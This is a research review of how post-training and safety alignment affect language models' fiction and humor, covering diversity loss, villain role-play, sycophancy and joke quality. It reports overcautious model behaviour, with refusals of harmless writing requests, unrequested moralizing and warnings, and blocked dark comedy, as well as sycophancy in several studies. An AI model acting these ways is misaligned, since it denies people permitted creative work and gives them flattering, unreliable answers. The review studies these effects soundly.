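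| Author's surprise ÷ model's | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

Tuning widened the gap in most model families, though not in Llama or Mistral, and the effect was smaller in larger models. The gap grew by 38 percent in the smallest OLMo-2 model and by 8 percent in the largest.

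A ratio above 1 is expected, since a model normally assigns higher probability to its own sentences than to somebody else's. Sui therefore relies more on pointwise mutual information, which compares how probable a sentence is with and without the preceding story. By that measure too, the models' sentences followed more predictably from the story than the authors' did, and the gap was about 25 percent wider for creative writing than for essays or news. Tuning had a less consistent effect. Among the eleven pairs of base and tuned models tested on *New Yorker* stories, the gap grew in seven, shrank in three and stayed the same in one.

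Sui also used a reward model trained on expert preferences to test whether quality correlates with unpredictability. More surprising sentences scored slightly higher, with correlations of about 0.07 for the authors' sentences and 0.11 for the models'. These correlations are too weak to make surprise a goal in its own right, but they are evidence against the idea that tuned models are more predictable only because they write better.

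### Elias in the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced one case of narrowing to the training data. They gave each of four tuned models five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times per version. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. About half the stories had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character named Elias. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

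The obvious explanation is that the models were trained on many stories like this. Olmo 3's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno were able to check. The table shows how many times four of the words occur per million words of text.

| Per million words | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's web data | Fiction in its post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
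| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names Elara and Elias are much more common in the post-training fiction than in novels, but still far rarer than in the models' own stories. Most of the nearly 79,000 stories in the post-training data are nothing like the lighthouse story, and many are fan fiction or contain adult material. The share of stories containing any of the 11 words was 3.0 percent in the SFT data, 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. A model that matched even the highest of these rates would use one of the words in only about one story in nine.

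Sharpening could turn a small lead into a large one. If a model set 5 percent of its stories in a lighthouse and 1 percent in each of 95 other places, cubing the probabilities would raise the lighthouse's share to 57 percent. However, Hamilton and Mimno tested no base model, so nobody knows whether the lighthouse had such a lead before post-training. The 8.0 percent figure also doesn't show that raters liked these stories, because it covers only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. DPO would make lighthouse stories more likely only if the word "lighthouse" were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

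The prompt may account for some of the mismatch. A request for fan fiction names its characters, while "Write a story" gives no details. If most of the generic stories in the data answer vague requests, lighthouses could be common in those stories but rare in the data overall. Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouse stories concentrated among generic fiction, though they also report similar behavior with more complex prompts.

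Hamilton and Mimno also suggest that alignment may lead models to favor the "safest" stories they have seen, those without copyrighted characters or sex. A story about a lonely lighthouse keeper fits that description. The 11 words had their highest rate in any dataset, 22.8 percent, in one drawn from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety data, but that dataset contributed only 101 stories. The researchers leave the idea to future work, so it remains untested.

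### The chat format as a trigger

Chatbot software wraps each user's message in a template, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave tuned models the same instructions with and without this template, then measured the mean pairwise distance between ten answers to each prompt. The results shown here are for two of their story tasks.

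| | WritingPrompts, template | WritingPrompts, plain | ROCStory, template | ROCStory, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT only) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Removing the template increased diversity in every case and doubled it on ROCStory for three of the five models. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased it only a little. Answers were also less varied with plain-text labels for the user and the assistant than with the instruction alone. With the template, entropy was lower near the start of the answer, which is also where Yang and colleagues found the greatest narrowing.

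The template can't fully explain the narrowing without training, because its markers mean nothing to a model until training gives them a meaning. But the result shows that a tuned model keeps some range that its usual format suppresses. It is less clear how much of that range is worth having, because these scores ignore quality and a model without its usual cues may give off-task answers, which also increases the distance between answers.

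### Narrow examples to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't compare answers, so people's preference for familiar text can't affect it directly. A model trained on varied examples should learn to write varied text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this, finding that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model and can raise or lower the model's diversity toward that of the examples.

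The problem may then lie in the SFT examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, follows 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models along three training routes. One route, for reasoning models, used SFT examples from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another, for ordinary assistants, used examples from several sources. The third skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning with rewards for tasks such as mathematics and code. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

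| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teachers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Several sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Training on narrow imitation data had already removed most of the diversity before any preference training, so DPO had little left to remove. The comparison is complicated because SFT for the assistant started from the reasoning model, which imitating the two teachers had already narrowed. That SFT recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity, which is good evidence that SFT on broader data can widen a model's range.

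Both SFT routes reduced the variety of stories by about the same amount. The base model's 16 answers to a writing prompt were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while the final models' answers were as varied as about 2.6. Turning off the reasoning model's written-out thinking barely changed this, so the thinking format was not the main cause. A language-model judge chose the final models' stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of their comparisons. Their rewards had nothing to do with fiction, so these results can't show whether reinforcement learning on people's taste in stories would also preserve variety.

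SFT may also pass on raters' tastes indirectly, since QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT models that supplied Olmo's examples are themselves tuned models. A large drop at SFT could therefore still be due to human preferences. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to run SFT on varied stories that people wrote without AI help, then run preference training on the same model.

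## How much of the loss comes from safety training itself?

Comparing a base model with its tuned version measures the combined effect of all post-training. Testing the model after each stage helps only a little, because developers mix safety examples into more than one stage.

### The missing experiment

To isolate safety training, a researcher would post-train the same base model twice. Both runs would follow the same recipe, except that one would replace the safety examples with an equal number of other examples. The two models would then write many stories from the same prompts. With a variety score V, such as the Vendi Score, the share of the loss that comes from safety data is

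share = (V_without − V_with) / (V_base − V_with)

where the subscripts stand for the model trained without safety data, the model trained with it, and the base model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Vendi Score for Olmo 3's stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, a loss of 4.3. If a version trained without safety data scored 2.8, safety data would account for about 5 percent of the loss. If it scored 5.0, the figure would be 56 percent. No published study appears to have measured this for fiction.

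The experiment wouldn't need a frontier laboratory. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) ran its own version of Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages on a data mixture that the Allen Institute has published dataset by dataset. Removing the safety datasets would still take some care. One of them, CoCoNot, supplies about 11,000 of the SFT examples. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's report on an earlier family of models, says that contrastive prompts like those in CoCoNot help stop a model from refusing safe requests. Dropping CoCoNot could therefore make a model more likely to refuse to write dark fiction.

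### Training runs with and without safety data

The Tulu 3 report also contains the closest thing to the missing experiment. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on their full SFT mixture, then repeated the training without the safety data. In another run, they left out WildChat, the collection of real conversations in which Gupta and colleagues found many requests for fiction.

| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | Full mixture | Without safety data | Without WildChat |
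|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 | 95.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| Average of all 12 scores | 60.1 | 58.0 | 58.9 |

Removing the safety data lowered the average score by 2.1 points, but about three-quarters of that drop came from the safety score itself. The score for everyday requests did not change, whereas removing WildChat cut it by 40 percent. The researchers describe their safety data as "generally orthogonal" to the rest.

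Safety examples therefore probably did little damage to Tulu's ordinary answers at the SFT stage. None of these benchmarks measures variety, so we can conclude little about it from this result. The researchers also removed the safety data only from SFT, and the largest drop in variety came later, with DPO.

Less reassuringly, Ettinger and colleagues saw scores drop after they added safety data to OLMo 2's training. But their base mixture was small, so there may have been too little other data to offset the safety data's effect.

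Other researchers have varied the share of safety data directly. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compares mixtures with 0, 15 and 100 percent safety data. The amount of general data also changes, from 60,000 examples in the 0 percent mixture to 30,000 in the 15 percent mixture. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes supervised fine-tuning on safety prompts alone and on general prompts alone. Both papers study harmful output and general usefulness, but their designs could be applied to fiction by adding stories and a measure of variety.

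*Safety Mid-Training* also shows that results can depend on who wrote the examples. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the model's own, usefulness rose from 63.7 to 69.0 percent and the success rate of attacks rose from 11.4 to 26.2 percent. GPT-4o wrote the answers to one large set of safety prompts in Tulu 3's data. A model trained without that set would lose some of GPT-4o's voice along with the caution, so either loss could explain a change in its prose.

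In *Unmasking the Imposters*, Tuck and Verma (2024) compared official chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 with "uncensored" versions made by hobbyists, after training them all further on tweets. Each model's task was to rewrite human tweets in different words while keeping the emotion. Tuck and Verma conclude that removing safety moderation makes the text more human-like and potentially more harmful. But the uncensored versions had also been fine-tuned differently and on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the moderation.

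### Caution and variety in the Olmo 3 models

If safety training caused most of the narrowing, more cautious models should generally be less varied. Two studies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models allow a rough check. The unsafe rates in the table come from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, which used SORRY-Bench and a similar benchmark, AILuminate. The last column gives the semantic diversity that *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found in the same models, as a percentage of the base model's.

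| | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 100% |
| Reasoning model after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 38% |
| Reasoning model, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 38% |
| Assistant after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 62% |
| Assistant, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 34% |

All four tuned models are safer and less varied than the base model, as expected under both the broad and the specific claim. Among the tuned models, however, the safest is also the most varied. Between SFT and the end of training, the assistant lost nearly half of its remaining diversity while its rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate doubled. The later training therefore narrowed its output without making it refuse more.

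Four models from one family aren't enough to answer the question, especially since their training data differed in many other ways. The diversity figures are averages over 15 tasks, only one of which is story writing. The unsafe rate measures how often a model complies with dangerous requests, so it could stay the same even if the model's fiction became gentler.

One way safety data could plausibly narrow writing is through repetition. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes safety datasets in which very different prompts all receive nearly the same answer, beginning with a phrase like "I'm sorry, but". Models trained on them became overconfident in these templates and started refusing harmless requests, such as a writer's request for a murder scene. These refusals don't by themselves explain why a model would write a quiet story about a lighthouse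 keeper. Hamilton and Mimno's idea that alignment favors the "safest" stories would connect the two, but it is untested.

### Villains in Moral RolePlay

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of safety training in how models play characters who lie, manipulate and hurt people, where it should be easiest to see. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, takes characters and scenes from an existing collection based largely on novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists who put themselves first, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The test set has 800 characters, 200 at each level, drawn from 325 scenes. Each model received a character profile and a scene, with instructions to play the part as an expert actor.

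A language model then looked for places where the character's words, actions or thoughts contradicted the profile, and rated each fault from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score for a character is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, D_m is the worst single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates longer performances for having more chances to go wrong.

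Average scores across all models were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Nearly three-quarters of the decline came between the flawed characters and the egoists. The pattern was the same with first-person and third-person prompts, and letting models reason before answering didn't help. By the formula, the gap between paragons and villains equals about one extra rating point per character, or one additional minor fault.

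The researchers illustrate the problem with a scene between two fantasy villains, Maeve and Erawan. In the original, Maeve changes shape to seduce Erawan and get into his tower. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain score, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 had Maeve call Erawan an "arrogant fool" and Erawan threaten to send her back in pieces. The judge gave GLM's Maeve one fault rated 4 and Claude's Maeve two faults rated 5 and 3. Before the bonus for speaking, GLM's Maeve scores 2.6 (5 − 2 − 0.4) and Claude's scores 0.5 (5 − 4 − 0.5).

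Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety alignment, but they tested no base models, and a base model might write egoists just as badly. Manipulative characters may be harder to write than Jean Valjean, who can mostly say what he means, because they have to say one thing while wanting another for a whole scene. Testing a base model on the same scenes would help to separate these explanations, as would scoring the novelists' own dialogue. If the judge found more faults in Maeve's original dialogue than in Valjean's, part of the gap would come from the judge.

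The scores fell most at the egoists, who make up 27.5 percent of the characters in the full collection, slightly more than paragons at 23.6 percent. This weakens rarity as an alternative explanation for the drop, although models may have seen few villains, who make up only 2.6 percent.

The results for individual traits only partly fit the safety explanation. Negative traits had a higher average penalty (3.41) than positive ones (3.16), and among villains the penalties were high for hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. But loyalty, which no developer trains a model to avoid, had a penalty of 3.43 even among paragons, higher than the 3.33 for cruelty among villains. Francis Begbie, the violent bully from *Trainspotting*, was among the villains the models played best.

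Maeve and Erawan's shouting match is also odd evidence for excessive safety, because Claude wrote a more aggressive villain when a model that had learned to avoid harm might be expected to write a gentler one. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes deceptive language more heavily than generic aggression, but they didn't test this. It is at least as likely that subtle scheming is harder to write than a quarrel.

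Their last argument is that models known for strong safety alignment do especially badly at playing villains. The four Claude entries came 10th, 12th, 14th and 16th out of 18 on villains, despite ranking near the top of a popular chatbot leaderboard. However, the researchers didn't measure how much safety training any model had received, and the two lowest places went to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max. A ranking on villains alone also doesn't separate general role-play skill from a specific difficulty with villains. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for paragons, so it still came fourth on villains even though its score fell by 0.67 points between the two, more than the average fall of 0.59.

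### Training a model to play villains

In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on the effect of adding villains' dialogue to a model's training data. They trained Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogue and raised the share that came from 21 villains in steps from 0 to 50 percent. As the share rose, the model's knowledge of its character improved, and it got better at keeping to the character's style and taking part in hostile social situations. Its scores on offensiveness and unfair bias got worse.

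The experiment makes the conflict between safety and role-play more credible because it deliberately changed only the mixture of characters. But practice at playing villains would probably make a model better at it whether or not safety training had held it back. The experiment shows that more villain data can make a model less safe, but it doesn't establish that making a model safer makes it worse at playing villains.

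A second experiment in the same paper addresses that question more directly. Tang and colleagues taught models to write a safety target and a role-play target before each reply, and then to follow both. They next added training examples in which a user's question was likely to lead a villain to say something dangerous, keeping only replies that a reward model rated as safe. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

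| | Safety | Role-play overall | Character's style | Hostile social behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary SFT | 0.550 | 0.593 | 0.576 | 0.344 |
| With targets | 0.594 | 0.618 | 0.644 | 0.396 |
| With targets and safe villain replies | 0.649 | 0.633 | 0.598 | 0.376 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, ordinary SFT | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.651 | 0.543 |
| With targets | 0.680 | 0.711 | 0.725 | 0.551 |
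| With targets and safe villain replies | 0.722 | 0.644 | 0.690 | 0.503 |

Adding the safe villain replies made both models safer, but both got worse at keeping to a character's style and at hostile behavior. This change, aimed specifically at safety, does seem to have weakened style, partly by design, because the researchers set a lower role-play target for the riskiest questions. Both models still ended up safer and better at style than with ordinary SFT, and Llama was also better at hostile behavior. Careful safety training evidently doesn't have to make a model worse at playing characters than it was before. These scores measure whether a character sounds right, so they can't show whether different villains would sound alike.

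### Removing flattery

Safety training and training to please people can produce similar prose. A model might give a story a comforting ending because it was trained to avoid upsetting readers or because raters liked comforting endings. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (Ling, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove only sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers instructed two tuned models to answer 400 opinion questions sycophantically, then trained each model to make such answers less likely when the instruction was absent. The training used no stories.

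The researchers trained a small model to predict which of two Reddit stories would get more upvotes. As a judge, it picked the changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's stories over the original's 88.2 percent of the time, and the changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 70.45 percent of the time. The improvement was much smaller on Creative Writing v3, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Llama's score rose from 40.2 to 42.0 and Qwen's from 31.1 to 34.2. A slight but consistent improvement could produce both results.

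Llama's stories also became more varied in wording. The share of distinct two-word sequences (distinct-2) rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and Self-BLEU fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Both measures barely changed for Qwen.

It isn't clear that the stories improved because the models became less sycophantic. Across 30 Llama checkpoints, lower sycophancy was almost perfectly correlated with higher story scores (−0.96), but both could have changed simply because training went on for longer. A more natural test measured how often the models accepted a wrong answer suggested by a user. Llama's rate fell only from 41.0 to 38.7 percent, while Qwen's fell from 63.6 to 56.5 percent. Yet Llama's stories improved far more than Qwen's, according to the Reddit-trained judge. Ling and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link.

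As a control, they applied the same general approach to safety behavior instead of sycophancy. Llama's stories improved slightly, but much less than when the target was sycophancy, and Qwen's got worse. If safety training were the main thing holding back these models' fiction, weakening it should have clearly helped both.

The control can't rule out a smaller effect. Both models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the comparison reports creativity scores but not how much the safety behavior changed. Removing a habit after training can also damage other abilities, so it isn't the same as never training the habit. When the researchers had Llama unlearn its own ordinary helpful answers, its stories won only 4.5 percent of comparisons with the original model's. Qwen's losses in the safety test could also come from damage caused by the procedure.

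### Intended limits and side effects

Developers chose some of the losses that safety training causes for writers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists preventing serious harm and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. The second goal could justify limits on fiction that would hurt nobody.

OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, leave a good deal of room for dark fiction. The blogger thezvi's summary of the February 2025 version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists only sexual content involving minors as prohibited outright. Hazardous information is restricted, and erotica and gore are acceptable in appropriate contexts. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that people should be able to create "without arbitrary restrictions", and that the Spec is meant to cover every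 reason the company wants a model to refuse. The rules have changed since 2024 and keep changing, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains, and they aren't evidence of how well training carried them out. But the February 2025 version does provide a standard for distinguishing intended refusals, such as declining to write sexual content about a child, from unintended failures, such as being unable to write a convincing liar.

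In the opening example of *The Rise of Darkness*, a user plays a game with the Joker, who explains how to build a bomb. The instructions would be dangerous whoever spoke them, so a rule against hazardous information covers them, but that rule doesn't require the Joker to be considerate. Yet when Tang and colleagues demonstrate their safer model, its chaos-loving villain assures the user that he would "never target innocent lives for fun". They present this as a success because the model has noticed a harmful topic, but it's a strange thing for such a villain to say.

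Models can also be overly cautious with requests that break no rule. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a user who asks how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. The model remarks that the subject "requires a careful response" before offering some strategy, and later warns that such actions might violate safety policies on violence. A judge counted this as a normal answer because the model hadn't refused. Studies that count only refusals would therefore miss this side effect, which could appear in a story as a narrator who repeatedly apologizes for the plot.

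Some interruptions may not come from the model's training. *Beyond Automation* (2025) describes a case in which safety filters derailed a story about Jing Ke, who tried to assassinate the future first emperor of China. If a filter runs separately from the model, a company can change it without retraining the model, which may already be able to write the scene well.

Unwanted moral lessons are harder to trace to safety training. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as a writing partner for 24 combinations of literary form and topic. In each session they asked, among other things, for the hero to realize that lying was the only way to save the day. The model moralized in a quarter of the sessions and softened the tone in about a fifth. It was sycophantic in 91.7 percent, although the three researchers, who annotated the sessions themselves, agreed poorly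 on what counted as sycophancy.

Li, Qu and Chang describe these habits as frequent by-products of safety alignment, but their figures give some reason to doubt this. The model moralized in 5 of 12 sessions on harmless topics, such as making breakfast, and in only 1 of 12 on serial killers, narcissists and viruses. If safety training caused the moralizing, it would be expected more often on the sensitive topics. Li, Qu and Chang suggest that the model is brief and cautious on those topics, which leaves less room for moralizing. With one model and 24 sessions, the difference could also be due to chance.

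Moral lessons and soft edges could equally come from the personality that developers give their assistants. OpenAI's announcement of the Model Spec describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", though users can ask for something else. Warmth suits an assistant, but fiction would be limited if every narrator had it. If a model carried this manner into its fiction, the cause would be deliberate post-training for personality, and removing every safety example from its data might not change its prose.

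## Does alignment make models less funny?

Alignment training could make a model less funny in two ways. A joke has to surprise, but post-training tends to concentrate a model's output on its most likely text, which may make its jokes stale. Many jokes also depend on taboo, insult or stereotype, and safety training discourages all three, so the jokes may also be tame.

Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* that theories of humor give a role to both surprise and discomfort. In incongruity theory, the punchline departs from what the setup led people to expect. Relief theory holds that laughter releases tension about subjects people repress, and superiority theory that people laugh at the misfortunes of others. In benign violation theory, a joke breaks a rule in a way that seems harmless. Only incongruity theory leaves much room for jokes that involve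 no discomfort.

Ajayi and Mitra (2026) argue in *HumorGen* that training a model to predict the next token conflicts with surprise. But a joke only has to surprise the listener. A model trained on many copies of the joke that the tomato turned red because it saw the salad dressing would give that punchline a high probability, but someone who has never heard it may still laugh. The argument also applies to base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, so it can't explain why alignment would make jokes worse.

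### The same 25 jokes

The best-known evidence of stale jokes comes from *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (Jentzsch and Kersting, 2023). In January 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. After they merged minor rewordings, 25 jokes made up more than 90 percent of the 1,008 they received. The four most common made up about half of the total and were about a tomato, a scarecrow who was outstanding in his field, a math book with too many problems, and atoms that make up everything. Based on the published counts, two people asking for a joke would have received the same one about 8 percent of the time.

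All 25 were old jokes that Jentzsch and Kersting could find on the web. That isn't necessarily a failure, since "tell me a joke" is usually a request for an existing joke, and people mostly retell jokes too. ChatGPT did write new jokes when asked about a particular subject, such as one about a neural network that goes to therapy for overfitting. But nearly all its jokes were puns in question-and-answer form, which is a small part of comedy.

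Jentzsch and Kersting suspected that the model had memorized the jokes in training, perhaps during RLHF, but they had no access to the model or its data. An example in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that a model can repeat jokes without preference training. Of ten jokes by a model after ordinary SFT, seven were either the one about atoms or one about a chicken at a séance. ChatGPT's 25 included versions of both. However, these jokes are common on the web, and the example includes no jokes by the base model, so SFT may have had little to do with the repetition.

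Nobody seems to have repeated the thousand requests with a recent model. Amir, Ngo and colleagues studied joke originality instead, in a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*, edited by Miller, Amir and colleagues (2026). Three professional comedians rated jokes for originality, including 200 each by GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Jokes that were less similar to a collection of a million Reddit jokes tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.37). Researchers can therefore use similarity as a rough automatic test for recycled material, but it would not detect a model repeating the same new joke to everyone.

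### Twenty comedians try it

Mirowski and colleagues recruited 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. Each spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion. The models averaged 54.6 out of 100 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

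Six of the comedians called the output bland or generic, and one compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Several used the models for structure or a first draft and wrote the funny parts themselves.

The comedians also objected to moderation. They reported trouble getting sexual material, offensive jokes and dark humor. One said that a model stopped responding to dark prompts because it treated them as a sign of suicide risk. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, while a third found that the model would write a monologue from the point of view of a white man. A rule meant to protect a minority group can stop members of that group from joking about their own lives. The comedians wanted to decide for themselves what to joke about, since they would edit the material before performing it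 anyway.

Moderation explains why a model won't write certain jokes, but not why its jokes about harmless subjects are dull. The comedians had other explanations, including the models' lack of personal experience and inability to see the audience. One also thought that material made to suit everybody would be nobody's favorite. That complaint is more about pleasing the average rater than about safety.

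Mirowski and colleagues predicted before the study that participants would complain about bias, censorship, missing context and blandness, and they asked about these subjects in the discussions. This may have encouraged some of the criticism. But the participants were comedians who already used AI, so they were probably more favorable to it than most comedians. None of them tried a base model.

### Are newer models funny?

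The clearest recent evidence from ordinary voters comes from a contest held in 2025 and 2026. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 teams submitted systems that wrote short jokes or captions. To prevent teams from relying on memorized jokes, the organizers required each joke to use an uncommon pair of words or respond to a recent headline. Anyone on the internet could vote, according to the MWAHAHA Competition's *Results* page. The organizers' entry, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first in every part of the contest.

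*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes a system that placed first in English and Chinese. The system had Claude and GPT-5 models write 50 candidates for each prompt, then picked one using a model of human preferences. Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that choosing the best joke is now harder than producing a good one. If so, a tuned model may be able to write funnier jokes than the one it gives a user who asks once. But all the contestants were machines, so the rankings don't show how their jokes compare with a person's.

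Lemmens, Genette and colleagues made that comparison for insult comedy, in another paper in the volume edited by Miller and colleagues. They mixed snippets of Comedy Central celebrity roasts with roasts by GPT-4o, and people who rated them without knowing which were which showed no significant preference. That doesn't prove the two were equally good, and reading a roast is different from watching one. Still, roasts consist largely of insults, so GPT-4o's post-training evidently hadn't removed its ability to write them.

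Leaderboards judged by language models are harder to interpret. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to compare jokes by nine models on two sets of prompts. GPT-5 came first on both, winning 84 percent of its comparisons, while Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct came last with about 6 percent. Three people then judged 90 pairs of fairly good jokes. They agreed with one another only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.416, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and adding the Llama judge to the group barely changed the figure, to 0.432. The judge therefore seems to agree with people about as well as they agree with one another.

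Other tests give more reason for caution about language-model judges. Agrawal and Mamidi, also in the 2026 workshop volume, compared jokes by five sizes of Qwen3. A language-model judge ranked the models exactly by size, while people found no significant difference overall and preferred the largest model only on themes where the raters agreed. Tikhonov and Ivanov also simply asked a language model which of two jokes was better. On three sets of human choices, it matched people 41, 32 and 37 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Ajayi and Mitra's judge may do better because its prompt is more detailed and asks it to identify comic techniques and faults. GPT-5's lead over a small model from 2024 is probably real, but the size of that lead depends on the judge.

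### Preference training on jokes

*HumorGen* directly tests how preference training affects humor. Two tuned models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, using six comic personas such as the Cynic and the Absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes. Ajayi and Mitra trained a 7-billion-parameter model by SFT on the ten best jokes for each prompt, then trained it further in two separate ways, DPO and O-GRPO. DPO used pairs of jokes, one from the top five and one from the bottom five. O-GRPO weighted each joke according to its rank among the 24.

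| Training | Rating by Llama judge | Chance of beating the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1128 | – |
| SFT, then DPO | 1124 | 49% |
| SFT, then O-GRPO | 1071 | 42% |

The last column shows the ratings converted into odds with the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO made no meaningful difference, and a second judge put it slightly ahead of SFT. O-GRPO made the jokes worse, which Ajayi and Mitra blame on its giving most jokes negative weights.

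This is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The same judge had already chosen the jokes for SFT, so DPO had little new information to add. The training used no human preferences. The researchers also didn't compare how varied the jokes were before and after DPO, which could have made the jokes more alike without changing how funny the average joke was.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Ajayi and Mitra trained the SFT model further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, and its rating fell from 1084 to 653. They explain that stand-up material depends on live delivery, which is plausible, but the rating would fall similarly if the judge preferred jokes in the style of a language model. In a separate check, the judge agreed with the consensus of three people on 58.3 percent of 60 pairs of jokes, so its ratings can't establish whether training on Eli's jokes made the model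 less funny.

### Are offensive jokes funnier?

If offensive jokes are funnier, a model that avoids them will be less funny. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) looked for this link in six tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They took 10,000 joke openings from Reddit's r/Jokes forum and had each model write five punchlines for each opening. The openings were harmless, but they came from jokes that a classifier had marked as stereotyped. One OLMo-2 punchline plays on two meanings of "bar" to joke about drunken Irish people.

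The researchers report that stereotyped or toxic jokes scored 10 to 21 percent higher for humor, but those are the largest increases for individual models. Averaged over the six models, the increase was about 7 percent for stereotyped jokes and 6 percent for toxic ones.

The scores came from a model trained to predict Reddit upvotes, so they may reflect what r/Jokes readers like. Dogra and colleagues raise this possibility, and Tikhonov and Ivanov's results support it. When Tikhonov and Ivanov trained a preference model on Reddit votes, it predicted people's choices in two other collections of jokes only 51 and 52 percent of the time. A joke's success on Reddit may therefore be a poor guide to whether other people would find it funny.

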